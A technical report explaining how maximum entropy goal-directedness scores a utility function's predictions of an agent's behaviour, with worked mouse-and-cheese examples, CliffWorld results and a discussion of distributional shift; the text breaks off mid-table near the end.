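# Distributional shift and the limits of predicting AI behaviour from a utility function

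## Predicting an AI's behaviour from a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or state of the world. An observer can use one to predict an AI system's behaviour without knowing how the system works inside. The observer assumes that the system acts to increase the number, works out what it would then do, and compares that with what it does. Economists and game theorists commonly treat people this way, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes. The method is useful for AI systems in particular because training can produce behaviour whose goals nobody wrote down. Such predictions can fail under distributional shift, which is a change in what situations occur and how often.

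### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosophical case for the method comes from Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers a person playing against a chess computer. The player could in principle predict the machine's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both were already hopeless in practice with the best machines of the time. The player can still work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of chess, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent with certain information and goals, and predict that it will do what those make reasonable. People do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right, we expect it to go right, and we don't need to know anything about mouse brains or maze experiments to predict this.

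Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well really has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) groups this view with Donald Davidson's under the name interpretationism. Prediction requires only the weaker claim that ascribing goals to a system is justified so far as it helps to predict the system. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) expressed this part of Dennett's view mathematically.

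Ascribing a goal to a system helps only if it yields better predictions than some baseline the observer could have had without it. Dennett pointed out that he could predict the behaviour of the lectern in his lecture room by supposing that it believed itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. The prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and Dennett had chosen the desire to fit. In the mathematical version, the baseline is random guessing.

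Researchers dispute whether the result is a fact about the system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that it is not. They say that if there is no cheese in the maze, no route serves the goal of getting cheese better than another, so a wandering mouse looks just like a mouse in pursuit. It is also unclear whether the goal was this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett held that nobody has to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is a perfectly objective matter. I think his view is closer to Rajcic and Søgaard's than it sounds.

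Once an observer has chosen which actions, outcomes and environment to consider, the accuracy of the prediction is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard are right, though, that nothing in the system determines those choices.

The intentional stance is appealing because it seems to predict behaviour that no one has observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures make food scarce. An observer can use that description to guess what bears will do as the climate changes, which a list of past hibernation dates would not allow. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" in 1971. They depend on what the observer assumes about the system's goals, information and constraints, and they fail wherever the system's design falls short of the ideal.

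### The mouse as a decision process

MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, but in a simpler setting than Dennett's. The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. It then moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

The standard terms for such a problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A *state* is the situation the system faces when it chooses, here which side the cheese is on. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, here move left or right. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Go towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on" and "always go left" are both policies.

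A *Markov decision process* combines these with an environment. At each step the system is in a state and takes an action, and the environment then produces the next state with a probability that depends only on that state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, stresses that this is a requirement on the description of the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. The chapter also stresses that actions affect later situations as well as immediate rewards.

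The mouse's utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. *Math for AI safety* states that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms of rationality behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, and that multiplying this function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences, so the particular numbers matter little.

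Many sources call the utility function a reward function, which can be confusing. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a reward function and trains the system on it. *Math for AI safety* warns against assuming that this is the same as the utility function that best describes the trained system. It adds that a theory that could derive one from the other would be an important advance.

One more definition is needed, for how often a policy reaches each state in a given environment. This is its *visit distribution*, which the technical literature calls the occupancy measure or, as in Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the occupancy distribution. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for a process without a fixed end:

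d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.9 the first three steps have weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the factor (1 − γ) makes all the weights add up to 1. The mouse chooses only once, so its visit distribution is simpler, with cheese on the left in half of the cases and on the right in the other half. In a larger maze the visit distribution would also depend on the policy, since a mouse that always turns left at the entrance never sees the passages on the right.

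### From utilities to probabilities

If the mouse were a perfect optimiser, the utility function would predict that it always goes to the cheese, and a single wrong turn would refute the prediction. Real systems make mistakes. Dennett's advice was to start from perfect rationality and revise downward as the evidence requires. The usual formal version does this with one number, the *rationality parameter* β, which says how sharply choices follow utility:

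P(action | state) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

For the mouse, going to the cheese has weight exp(β) and going away has weight exp(−β). At β = ln 2, these weights are 2 and ½, so the chance of going to the cheese is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

| β | Chance of going to the cheese |
|---|---|
| −log 2 (about −0.69) | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
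| log 2 (about 0.69) | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| infinity | 1 |

Negative values describe a mouse that avoids the cheese. The policy the rule gives for a particular β is called the *soft-optimal policy*. Under it, better actions are more probable, but not certain unless β is infinite.

Under this rule, the more utility a mistake loses, the less likely it is. Suppose the mouse could also stay where it is, for a utility of 0. At β = log 2 the three weights are 2, 1 and ½, so it goes to the cheese with probability 0.57, stays with probability 0.29 and walks away with probability 0.14. A real animal might err differently, for instance by freezing whenever it hears a noise, and no value of β would capture that. β also doesn't mean much by itself, because doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

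MacDermott and colleagues derive the exponential rule from the principle of maximum entropy, under which the observer assumes no more regularity than the evidence supports. Suppose the mouse averages a utility of 0.6. It could do so by reaching the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, or by reaching it every time it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. The average gives no evidence that the mouse does better on one side, so the principle selects the first policy, which is the one the exponential rule produces.

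In a sequence of choices, the expected utility of an action includes the utility expected from later steps. The calculation works backwards from the last step, assuming at each step that later choices will also be soft-optimal with the same β. A good position therefore raises the expected utility of the action that leads to it only to the extent that a system of that competence would take advantage of it.

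### Scoring a prediction

The rule gives probabilities, so one action can't show it to be simply right or wrong. The observer needs a way to score probabilities, usually the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that the prediction assigned to the action the AI took. A perfect prediction scores 0, and any other prediction scores below 0.

A prediction that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability 0.8 scores log 0.8 = −0.22 when it does and log 0.2 = −1.61 when it goes the other way. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the average score is −0.50. A coin-flip prediction scores log 0.5 = −0.69 whatever the mouse does. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, so predicting one fair binary choice with certainty scores 0.69 nats more than guessing. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, is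 how much the prediction with the best β improves on guessing.

This score penalises overconfidence heavily. An observer who set β at 2 would predict the cheese with probability 0.98, gain a little on each success and lose 4.02 nats on each failure. For the same mouse, the observer's average would be −0.82, which is worse than the coin's. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the score as an incentive for calibration because an observer gets the best average by stating the true frequencies.

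### Two sources of distributional shift

A utility function and a β together give a probability for every action in every state, including states that the system has never entered. The score depends only on the probabilities in states where someone observed the system's behaviour, and it weights each state by how often it came up. Researchers describe that range of situations, at those frequencies, as *on distribution*.

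The lopsided mouse reaches the cheese on 80% of trials when the cheese is on each side half the time, and the prediction of 0.8 averages −0.50, just as it does for the even-handed mouse. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse reaches it on only 60% of trials, and the same prediction averages −0.78, which is worse than guessing, even though the mouse's policy hasn't changed. An observer who had tallied the two sides separately would have predicted this, but no tally helps with a state that never occurred. A utility function can also do well on one distribution only because it is correlated there with whatever drives the behaviour, in which case it is a *spurious goal*.

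Moving the cheese changes the environment. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that learned from summer data and is then used when the roads are snowy, a change the algorithm did not cause.

The system's own choices can also change the situations it encounters. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. Their main example is a content recommender whose suggestions alter users' interests or drive some users away, so its audience changes. They don't regard the effect as bad in itself. A collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts, and in reinforcement learning the aim is normally to reach better states through action. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, also distinguishes shifts that a system causes from those that arise independently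 of it. In a larger maze, the mouse could cause a shift by turning right at the entrance where it used to turn left. The walls and the cheese would stay where they were, but the mouse would make every later choice in passages where nobody has compared its behaviour with a prediction.

Not everyone would count that as a distributional shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) rightly complain that researchers use the term for several different things. They reserve it for cases in which at least one of five components changes: the starting states, what the system observes, how its policy turns into actions, how the environment responds, or how it gives reward. They treat a change in how often the system visits each state as an effect of a shift or of ordinary learning, not as a source of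 shift. That is sensible for someone who wants to know what a training method is robust to. The wider sense is more useful for an observer testing a utility function, because an untested prediction about the right-hand passages is equally untested whether the experimenter put the mouse there or it walked in by itself.

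## How a utility function is scored on the behaviour it predicts

To compute maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the observer works out what the utility function predicts at every level of competence, from the worst possible performance to the best, and keeps the prediction that best fits the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues defined it this way so that a system doesn't have to be a perfect optimiser to count as goal-directed.

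### A prediction for every level of competence

An expected utility is *attainable* if some policy achieves it. For the mouse, every value from −1 to +1 is attainable. Several policies can share the same value, and the observer picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one whose choices are hardest to predict:

H(π) = −E_π [ Σₜ log π(action at step t | state at step t) ]

The even-handed mouse (80% on both sides) and the lopsided one (100% on the left, 60% on the right) both have an average utility of 0.6. The even-handed policy has higher entropy (0.50 nats, compared with 0.34), so it is the prediction for a utility of 0.6.

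Brian Ziebart introduced *causal* entropy for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a utility function from observed behaviour. As Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. Ordinary entropy, taken over the whole course of events, would also count randomness in the environment. If one passage of a maze had a trapdoor that opened at random, a prediction based on ordinary entropy would give the agent a higher probability of taking that passage merely because the outcome there is uncertain.

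Game theory provides another argument for choosing the highest-entropy prediction. If an adversary may pick the true policy from all those that fit the evidence, this prediction has the smallest expected loss under the logarithmic score. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adopts the maximum-entropy principle as the least biased way to explain an expert's behaviour.

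In a Markov decision process, each attainable expected utility has exactly one maximum entropy policy, which is the soft-optimal policy for some β, so the observer only has to vary β. For the mouse, the expected utility is 0.6 when β is 0.69, +1 when β is infinity, and −1 when β is minus infinity.

The backwards calculation for several choices in a row is called *soft value iteration*. At the last step the value of an action is simply its expected utility, and at every earlier step it is

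Qₜ(s, a) = E [ uₜ + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)) ]

Here uₜ is the utility received at step t, s′ is the next state, and the sum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(β × Q).

Suppose the cheese is two steps to the mouse's right, the mouse has two moves, the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and 0 otherwise, and β = log 3, or about 1.10. If the first move is to the right, a second move to the right has weight 3 and one to the left has weight 1, so the mouse goes right again with probability ¾. If the first move is to the left, the cheese is out of reach and both second moves have weight 1. The weight of a first move is the sum of the weights of the second moves that can follow it, which is 4 for right and 2 for left. The mouse therefore starts to the right with probability ⅔ and gets the cheese half the time. A mouse that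 moved at random would get it a quarter of the time.

The values in this calculation add a bonus for randomness to the utility that the mouse can expect. After a first move to the right, the rule gives a value of log 4 / log 3 = 1.26, of which 0.75 is the chance of cheese from there and 0.51 is the bonus. Gleave and Toyer describe the agent in this model as maximising its return plus an entropy bonus, which lets the observer treat imperfect actions as random mistakes.

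### The formula

Write π_β for the soft-optimal policy and |A| for the number of available actions. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

The first logarithm scores the prediction and the second scores a uniform guess. For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2. The prediction then averages −0.50 and the guess averages −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For the optimal mouse, the best β is infinite, the prediction scores 0, and MEG is 0.69 nats.

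The subscript in E_π means that the average runs over the situations that the policy itself gets into. Written out, the expectation is

Σₜ Σₛ P_π(state s at step t) × (average advantage over guessing in state s)

The first factor is the probability that the policy itself visits a given state at each step. If the policy never reaches a state, this factor is zero and the state doesn't affect the score, however badly the utility function would predict behaviour there. In the two-step example, a mouse that always goes right first gets the same score whatever it would have done after going left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, two almost identical policies can get very different scores.

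MEG can also be read as a measure of evidence. If an observer starts with even odds between "this mouse is after the cheese, at this level of competence" and "this mouse moves at random", each trial with the 80% mouse typically multiplies the odds in favour of the first by exp(0.19), or 1.21, so twenty trials multiply them by about 47. Each trial with the optimal mouse doubles the odds, so twenty trials multiply them by about a million.

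An observer who has recordings of behaviour but not the policy can estimate the score by averaging over the recordings. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but that is true only if β is chosen in advance. If a mouse moves at random and an observer watches two trials, there is a 50% chance that the mouse gets the cheese both times or misses it both times. The best-fitting β is then plus or minus infinity, and the estimate is 0.69 nats per trial, although the mouse's true score is 0. The error shrinks with more recordings.

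### Finding the best β

The algorithm for a known utility function starts from some value of β and repeatedly adjusts it. Each time, it runs soft value iteration to get the predicted policy, subtracts that policy's expected utility from the real policy's, and adds a multiple of the difference to β. So β rises when the real policy does better than predicted and falls when it does worse.

The slope of the score with respect to β is the difference in expected utility between the observed behaviour and the predicted policy. In the one-choice case, the log-probability of an action is β times its utility, minus the logarithm of the sum of the weights. As β increases, the first term changes at a rate equal to the action's utility, and the second at a rate equal to the predicted policy's average utility.

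For the 80% mouse, the predicted expected utility at a given β is tanh β. Starting at β = 0 and adding the full difference each time, the algorithm goes as follows:

| β | Predicted expected utility | Actual minus predicted | Score at this β (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.063 | 0.190 |
| 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.020 | 0.192 |
| 0.683 | 0.593 | 0.007 | 0.193 |
| 0.693 (the limit) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.193 |

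The score is a concave function of β, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one. For the optimal mouse, the difference never reaches zero and β grows without bound, but the score still converges to 0.69.

The slope formula implies that, over a whole sequence of choices, the contributions from later positions cancel on average. The prediction's score is then β times the policy's expected utility, minus a quantity that depends on β and the environment but not on the policy. In a given environment, a policy's score for a known utility function therefore depends only on the policy's expected utility. The score is zero when the policy does as well as random choice, and it rises as the policy's expected utility moves further from that level in either direction.

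In the two-step example, two mice that each get the cheese 90% of the time can fail in different ways. One fails only by starting to the left, while the other always starts to the right and sometimes turns back. Both score 0.95 nats out of a possible 1.39, because the score depends only on how often a mouse gets the cheese. The lopsided and even-handed mice both score 0.19 for the same reason.

Soft value iteration depends on what would happen under actions that the system didn't take, so recordings of behaviour alone are not enough to compute MEG. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require that the observer can run other policies in the environment, though the observer doesn't need an explicit causal model of it.

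### When the utility function is unknown

Often an observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases they take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The observer can specify the class by naming target variables, and the class then includes every utility function that depends only on those variables. Scale doesn't matter, so if the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three functions to consider: one that assigns higher utility to getting it, one that assigns higher utility to missing it, and one that assigns the same utility to both.

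For larger classes, the algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with β, again by comparing the real policy with the predicted one. It searches for a utility function whose soft-optimal policy has the same visit distribution as the real policy. If the utility function had a separate number for each state, the algorithm would (for positive β) raise the numbers of states the real policy visits more often than predicted and lower those of states it visits less often.

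This search can stop short of the maximum because the score is generally not a concave function of a network's parameters, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score. When the observer must also estimate the values by sampling, the bound itself is approximate.

### Bounds, scale and sign

For any policy, MEG lies between zero and the sum of log |A| over all the decisions. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. A policy gets the maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function, or the only worst one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and actions, so a score of 10 nats could be close to the maximum in a small environment and far below it in a large one.

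The lower bound is zero because random choice is one of the available predictions (β = 0) and scores zero against itself, so the best prediction can't score less. The original proof was different and wrong. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader objected that an expected log-probability has no lower limit, since a prediction that gives a tiny probability to what actually happens can score arbitrarily low. The author agreed that the proof was nonsense and replaced it. The proposition still holds because the maximum over β rules out such predictions.

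The reader also objected that a policy may need to be the only optimal one to get the maximum score. If two routes to the cheese are equally good and the mouse always takes the same one, the prediction still splits evenly between them, even at infinite β, and the score is 0.69 nats below the maximum. The author replied that following one of many optimal policies is weaker evidence of a goal, because it is more likely to happen by accident. Every policy is optimal for a constant utility function, but it would be absurd to conclude that everything pursues that function. This is a good answer if MEG measures evidence, though it also means that a low score doesn't imply poor performance.

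Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. If the observer instead fixes β at 1 in the exponential rule, the score depends on the scale of the utilities. Doubling them raises the optimal mouse's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018 and lowers the 80% mouse's from −0.53 to −0.82, although the mice and their goals haven't changed. MEG avoids this problem because the best β halves when the utilities double.

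MacDermott and colleagues built MEG on maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In its basic form, that method starts with a list of features, such as how often the agent reaches food or hits a wall. It looks for the most random policy with the same feature averages as the observed one, and uses the resulting weights as a utility function, which is therefore always a weighted sum of the chosen features. One of the main differences is that MEG requires the prediction to match only one average, the expected utility, and allows the utility function to have any form.

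Since the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for a utility function that favours getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because their measure concerns how unlikely a level of performance is to arise by chance, and a mouse that reliably misses the cheese isn't missing it by chance. They note that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when the policy does worse than random choice. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a later measure that does give negative scores for doing worse than random, with 0 for random performance and 1 for making full use of one's capabilities. A model with limited abilities can therefore score 1 without solving the task perfectly.

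### The choice of variables

A policy always scores zero for a utility function that depends only on things the policy can't affect. Otherwise, the score depends heavily on which variables the observer picks.

If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. A score can also be misleading if the utility function leaves out the variable that matters. For example, a mouse looking for warmth might score close to zero for every utility function over cheese. The level of detail can matter too, such as whether the target variable records only that the mouse got some cheese or also how much.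 For a system that follows instructions, the target has to include the instruction, since otherwise its behaviour will seem to change direction for no reason.

Even a well-chosen variable may be a means and not an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a target only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. If a mouse can get cheese only by ending up on the right square, it will look at least as goal-directed towards being on certain squares as towards cheese. In their example, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This helps an observer detect goals without waiting for distant consequences, but makes it harder to tell which variable the system would still pursue if influencing the intermediate variables no longer influenced the target.

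### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility scores, they modelled the utility function as a neural network over states, with one hidden layer of 256 units.

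One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the right-hand column. An optimal policy for each version scored as follows, in nats:

| Squares along each side of the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

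MacDermott and colleagues give error ranges of two standard deviations for the neural network runs. The known-utility calculation involves no randomness.

The known-utility score falls by 43% when the goal grows from one square to two, although the policy is optimal in both cases. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence. The unknown-utility score stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the actual reward does. The known-utility score rises again between three squares and four, although the text describes a steady decrease.

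The first row of the table also shows a weakness in the search. A network of that size should be able to represent the true reward, or something close to it, over 40 squares, so the unknown-utility score should be at least 37.8. The algorithm found only 34.3.

The other experiment varied how well the agent played. Its policies made a random move with probability ε and otherwise took the best action:

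| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

The two tables may come from experiments with different settings, so they don't establish that 10% random moves cut the known-utility score from 37.8 to 2.4. Both experiments use CliffWorld and include a one-square goal, but MacDermott and colleagues give the episode length and other parameters only in their code, and the second experiment has no row for ε = 0 that would link it to the first.

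A rough calculation suggests that the episodes were of similar length. If there are four possible moves and no discounting, a perfectly predicted move is worth log 4 = 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 needs at least 28 moves. If 10% of moves are random, even a perfect forecast of the probabilities gains only about 0.95 to 1.04 nats per move, depending on whether a random move can be the best one. A score of 26.1 then needs at least 26 to 28 moves. These figures are compatible with a single setting but don't establish it, so the drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is only a plausible reading.

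Figures within the second table can safely be compared. At ε = 0.1, the reward that the policy was built to maximise predicts its behaviour only 2.4 nats better than chance, while a utility function fitted to that behaviour predicts it 26.1 nats better. This is probably because these policies walk off the cliff as readily as they waste a step, whereas the soft-optimal prediction gives a low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. To avoid scoring very badly when those mistakes occur, the observer has to lower β, which makes the prediction vague everywhere. A fitted utility function doesn't have to match the actual reward, so it can treat most wrong moves as about equally bad.

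The utility function that best predicts a policy in the situations where the observer fitted it can be quite different from the reward that produced the policy. A high unknown-utility score shows that some goal fits the behaviour well in those situations, but not that the same goal would fit elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues leave the idea of testing this with interventions to future work.

### Comparing agents with devices

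Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging a utility function's predictions. Treating a thermostat as a system that wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour very well, but so does a rule that mentions no goals, "if it is colder than 20 degrees, turn on the heating". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) centre on this comparison in *Agents and Devices*. They ask how probable it is, given a system's behaviour, that the system is an *agent*, which an observer describes by what it optimises, rather than a *device*, which an observer describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs.

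An observer can use Bayes' rule to judge whether a system is better described as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. The observer gives each kind of description a prior probability of ½ and divides it among the devices or agents under consideration. In the most general version, shorter descriptions get more weight. The observer then calculates how probable the observed actions were under each kind and updates the priors. By this standard, a system can be an agent even if it does no planning. For example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only maps positions to moves, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

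Agents in this model choose one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise make a mistake, with serious mistakes as likely as minor ones. This model would fit the CliffWorld policies better than the exponential rule does. The observer averages over all possible values of ε instead of picking the best one.

In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices were rules that choose a move from the previous move and whatever is in front of the triangle. There are more than 10¹⁴ such rules, even without randomness. Their method classified some paths as the work of a device and others as the work of an agent. A triangle that changed its goal could still count as an agent if the changes were rare.

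Their formulas can give different probabilities of being an agent to two mice that have the same MEG score. In this example, each mouse has ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, and the possible devices are rules that fix a separate chance of success for each side. The even-handed mouse succeeds four times out of five on each side, and its probability of being an agent is 0.65. The lopsided mouse succeeds five times on the left and three times on the right, and its probability is 0.42. Both mice succeed eight times out of ten and score 0.19 nats on MEG. The lopsided mouse's probability is lower because the device description can fit the difference between the sides, which a goal of getting cheese doesn't explain.

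The drawback of this finer distinction is that the answer depends on which devices the observer considers and how much prior weight each one gets. Orseau and colleagues accept that this makes agency relative to the observer. MEG doesn't require a list of devices, and it gives a graded score, whereas their method gives the probability that a system belongs to one of two classes. Both methods use only the actions the system took in the states it reached, so neither tests it in situations it didn't encounter.

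## Why two almost identical policies can get very different scores

Because maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) counts only the situations that a policy reaches, two policies that differ only in the start state can get scores that MacDermott and colleagues call "arbitrarily different". They give no worked example, so the one below applies their definition, and both the example and its calculations are original to this report.

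### A fork with two regions

A mouse stands at a fork. One path leads to region L and the other to region R, and the mouse can't come back. In either region, it makes n choices between turning left and turning right. Every right turn leads to a piece of cheese, and every left turn leads to an empty square. The utility is the number of pieces of cheese the mouse gets.

Mouse A enters L and mouse B enters R. Otherwise they have the same policy, which is to always turn right in L and to toss a coin at every turn in R.

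With n = 10, each region has 19 states in which a mouse has to choose. One is the entrance, and the other 18 are a square with cheese and a square without it at each of the nine later turns. The fork brings the total for both regions to 39, and the two mice make the same choice in 38 of them.

Both regions offer the same amount of cheese, so the soft-optimal policy picks each path with probability ½ at any β, and the choice at the fork adds nothing to either score. Inside a region, the predicted chance of a right turn is always exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)), because no turn affects how much cheese the mouse can get later. Mouse A turns right all ten times, so its best β is infinite. Each turn adds log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, which gives a score of 6.93 nats. Mouse B turns right half the time, so its best β and its score are both 0.

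For any n there are 4n − 1 states, the mice agree in all but one, and their scores differ by n log 2. With n = 100 they agree in 398 of 399 states, yet mouse A scores 69.3 and mouse B scores 0. As the regions get longer, the mice agree in a larger share of states, but the difference between their scores grows. A large gap remains even if each score is divided by the maximum possible. Mouse A gets 91% of the maximum at n = 10 and 99% at n = 100, while mouse B gets 0% in both cases.

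The difference is still 6.93 if the observer can choose the utility function. For mouse A, a utility function that also rewards being in L predicts the choice at the fork and raises the score to 11 log 2, or 7.62. For mouse B, the best utility function rewards only entering R. It predicts the choice at the fork but can't predict the coin tosses, so the score is 0.69.

The example works because the shared policy is systematic in one region and random in the other. If the mice turned right everywhere, both would score 6.93 for cheese, even though they would still spend their time in different places.

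### Scores for mixtures

Suppose a mouse enters L with probability p and otherwise behaves like A and B. It turns right with an overall frequency of (1 + p)/2, and the best β predicts exactly that frequency at every turn. Its score for cheese is

n × [ log 2 − H((1 + p)/2) ]

where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. With an open utility function, the observer can come as close as desired to predicting the mouse's true probabilities in every state, and the score is log 2 − H(p) + p × n log 2. For n = 10:

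| Probability of entering L | Score for cheese | Score with an open utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.93 | 7.62 |
| 0.99 | 6.62 | 7.50 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 6.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 3.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that enters R in one run out of ten loses 29% of its score for cheese. The score falls so quickly because a single β has to cover both regions. At p = 0.5, the prediction is a 75% chance of a right turn everywhere, which is too low in L and too high in R.

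The score for cheese at p = 0.5 is also well below 3.47, the average of the scores at the two ends. MEG is convex, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. For a fixed β, the score is a sum over states and actions of the frequency of each state and action multiplied by log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|). The second factor doesn't depend on the policy under study, so the sum is linear in the frequencies. In the example, β = 0 gives a score of 0 at every p, β = 1 gives 5p − 1.20, and β = 3 gives 15p − 8.55. Each β gives one such line, and MEG at a given p is the value of the highest line there. A maximum of linear functions is always convex. Leaving the utility function open only adds more lines, so MEG is convex in that case too.

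A mixture of policies therefore never scores more than the weighted average of their separate scores. Here, a mixture means that something selects one policy at the start of each run and the system follows it to the end. The rule doesn't cover averaging the action probabilities state by state, which can produce different visit frequencies. It does apply to recordings pooled from several systems, or from several versions of one system. If half of a group of mice always go to the cheese and the other half always avoid it, every mouse scores 0.69 on its own, but the pooled recordings score 0. We therefore can't infer how any one system would score from a low pooled score, although a high pooled score guarantees that at least one system scores at least that high by itself.

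### What "almost identical" means

The Hamming distance between two policies is the number of states in which they act differently. In *Focus*, adamShimi (2020) proposed using such a distance to measure goal-directedness. The method collects all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce for a given goal, including poorly trained ones, and measures how close the system's policy is to the nearest of them. A bad Go player can then count as fully directed at winning. For policies that involve chance, adamShimi suggested a distance based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average increase in log loss, in nats, from predicting one distribution when another is true.

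In a comment on the post, Michele Campolo described a case in which this distance is misleading. An agent on a row of N squares can always either step forward or go back to the first square. One agent learns to reach square k and another square k + 1. Their policies differ only at square k, so the share of squares on which they differ approaches zero as the row gets longer, although their goals remain different. adamShimi replied that perhaps nobody can tell the two goals apart by behaviour.

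MEG gives the two agents very different scores. Suppose k = 5 and each agent has five moves. The agent that aims for square 6 reaches it. Only one of the 32 possible sequences of moves does this, so the agent scores 5 log 2 = 3.47 nats. The other agent makes the same first four moves and then turns back. It scores log(32/31) = 0.03 nats for missing square 6, because a random mover would also miss it 31 times out of 32. The length of the row doesn't affect either score, because neither agent goes further than square 6.

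The distance between two policies also depends on how the observer weights the states. In Campolo's example, the agent that aims for square 5 returns there every fifth move, so the two policies disagree on a fifth of its choices even if the row has a million squares. Weighting states by how often a policy visits them brings the distance closer to what an observer would see.

The mice at the fork look similar even with this weighting. They disagree on one of the eleven choices that mouse A makes. To see how different their runs are, an observer has to compare the visit distributions themselves:

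| Comparison of mouse A with mouse B | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
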